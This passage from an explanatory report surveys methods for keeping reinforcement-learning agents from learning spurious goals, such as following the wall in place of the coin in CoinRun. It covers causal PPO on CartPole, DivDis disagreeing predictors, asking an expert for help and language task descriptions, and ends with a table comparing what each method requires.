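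The method has only been tested on short lists of state variables, not images, and a swap can break a real causal link as well as a spurious one. It would probably not solve the coin game. Moving the wall away from the coin in a stored state is easy, but the learned model must then predict whether the reward is at the coin or at the wall, and its training data fit both.

In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much an agent's performance depends on knowing the right factors. They added eight spurious inputs to CartPole's four real ones. The extra inputs revealed the best action during training but were random noise in the test. Standard PPO received all twelve inputs, while "CausalPPO" received only the four real ones.

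| Version of CartPole | Standard PPO, training | Standard PPO, test | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The designers of the causal agent had removed the inputs it should ignore, so the agent didn't discover them itself. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct list of factors helps, but doesn't test a way to find one. With the heavier pole, the causal agent also scored much lower in training, so a developer who compared training scores would have chosen the wrong agent.

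Another experiment in the same survey covers a causal factor missing from the observation. A hidden variable determined the best action in each episode, and a network learned to infer it from the observations, actions and rewards so far. Average success across four simple games rose from 74.7% to 98.7%. This approach helps when the history contains information about the missing factor.

### Training predictors that disagree

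If either the coin or the wall could explain all the training data, a developer can train a predictor for each hypothesis and let a person choose. DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn published in 2022, trains several classifiers that must all fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled test observations, it also minimizes the mutual information between the classifiers' answers, which measures how much knowing one classifier's answer helps predict another's. A person then labels a few observations on which the classifiers disagree.

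In the simplified coin frames, for example, the coin and the wall appear together in training but independently in the test, and the label is whether there is a coin. If one classifier detects the coin and the other the wall, their outputs on test frames are independent, so the mutual information between them is 0, compared with 1 bit if both detect the coin. A less useful pair, in which one classifier outputs yes when either object is visible and the other only when both are, has 0.12 bits. The method therefore favours the coin–wall pair, and a single correct label on a frame with only one object shows which classifier to keep. If one label in ten is wrong, the majority of three such labels identifies the right classifier 97% of the time.

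Armstrong and colleagues applied a related idea to CoinRun. They reported that their agent went for coins that had been moved, even though it received no new reward information from the changed levels.

The method takes little human effort, but the developer needs observations from the test environment before deployment. If few of these observations show the coin away from the wall, the classifiers may disagree about something else. The classifiers may also not include the right hypothesis, in which case the person can only pick the least bad one.

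### Asking for help

An agent can also hand control to an expert when it is unsure. This needs no test data in advance, but an expert must be available throughout deployment, and the agent has to recognize when to ask.

When the coin and the wall are on opposite sides, the two-mechanism agent from the analysis of rewards picks the wrong side 96% of the time. A rule that makes the agent ask for help whenever its preferred action has a probability below 90% would never trigger, because the agent is confident in the wrong action.

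Trinh and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in CoinRun. Asking for help improved the agent's performance, but when it used rules based on its internal state to decide when to ask, it tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. The agent did not seem to represent the coin internally. A detector that compares raw images might detect a moved coin, but it might also trigger a request for help at every new background. Disagreement between predictors trained as above is a more specific signal, if test observations are available.

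### Describing the task in language

Starace (2023) proposed describing the task to the agent in words. "Get the coin" contains information that the training levels lack, since it names one of the two objects that always appear together.

The agent still has to connect the words to the right factor. If every training level comes with the same sentence, the agent can ignore it without losing reward. Training would need scenes that allow several tasks, such as getting the coin in one run and touching a crate in another, so that only the words determine which action is right. A model already trained on images and text may be able to recognize a coin but not use that ability when it acts, like the robots that Jiang and colleagues tested.

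Collecting varied tasks takes more effort than writing descriptions. Words can also be as ambiguous as rewards. For example, "go to the yellow line" doesn't specify what the maze agent should do when it finds a yellow gem and a red line.

### What each method requires

The table includes three methods from earlier sections for comparison. "New levels" means training data in which the factors appear in new combinations.

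| Method | Environment labels | Test observations | New levels | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction, including the block MDP version | Yes | No | Only if the existing environments don't vary the causes | A list of variables |
| Invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation | Yes | No | Only if the spurious correlation is equally strong in all environments | None |
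| Swapping state variables (Ding and colleagues) | No | No | No, a learned model generates the altered data | A list of state variables |
| Removing spurious inputs by hand | No | No | No | Which inputs are causal |
| Disagreeing predictors | No | Yes, without labels | No | A few labels where the predictors disagree |
| Asking for help | No | No | No | Throughout deployment |
| Task descriptions in language | No | No | Yes, scenes that allow several tasks | The descriptions |
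| Last-layer retraining | No | No | Yes, a small balanced set | Labels for that set |
| Regret-based training | No | No | Yes, from a generator that can separate the factors | None, if the reward is correct |
| Tie training | No | No | Pairs of answers that differ in spurious factors | Which answers are equally good |
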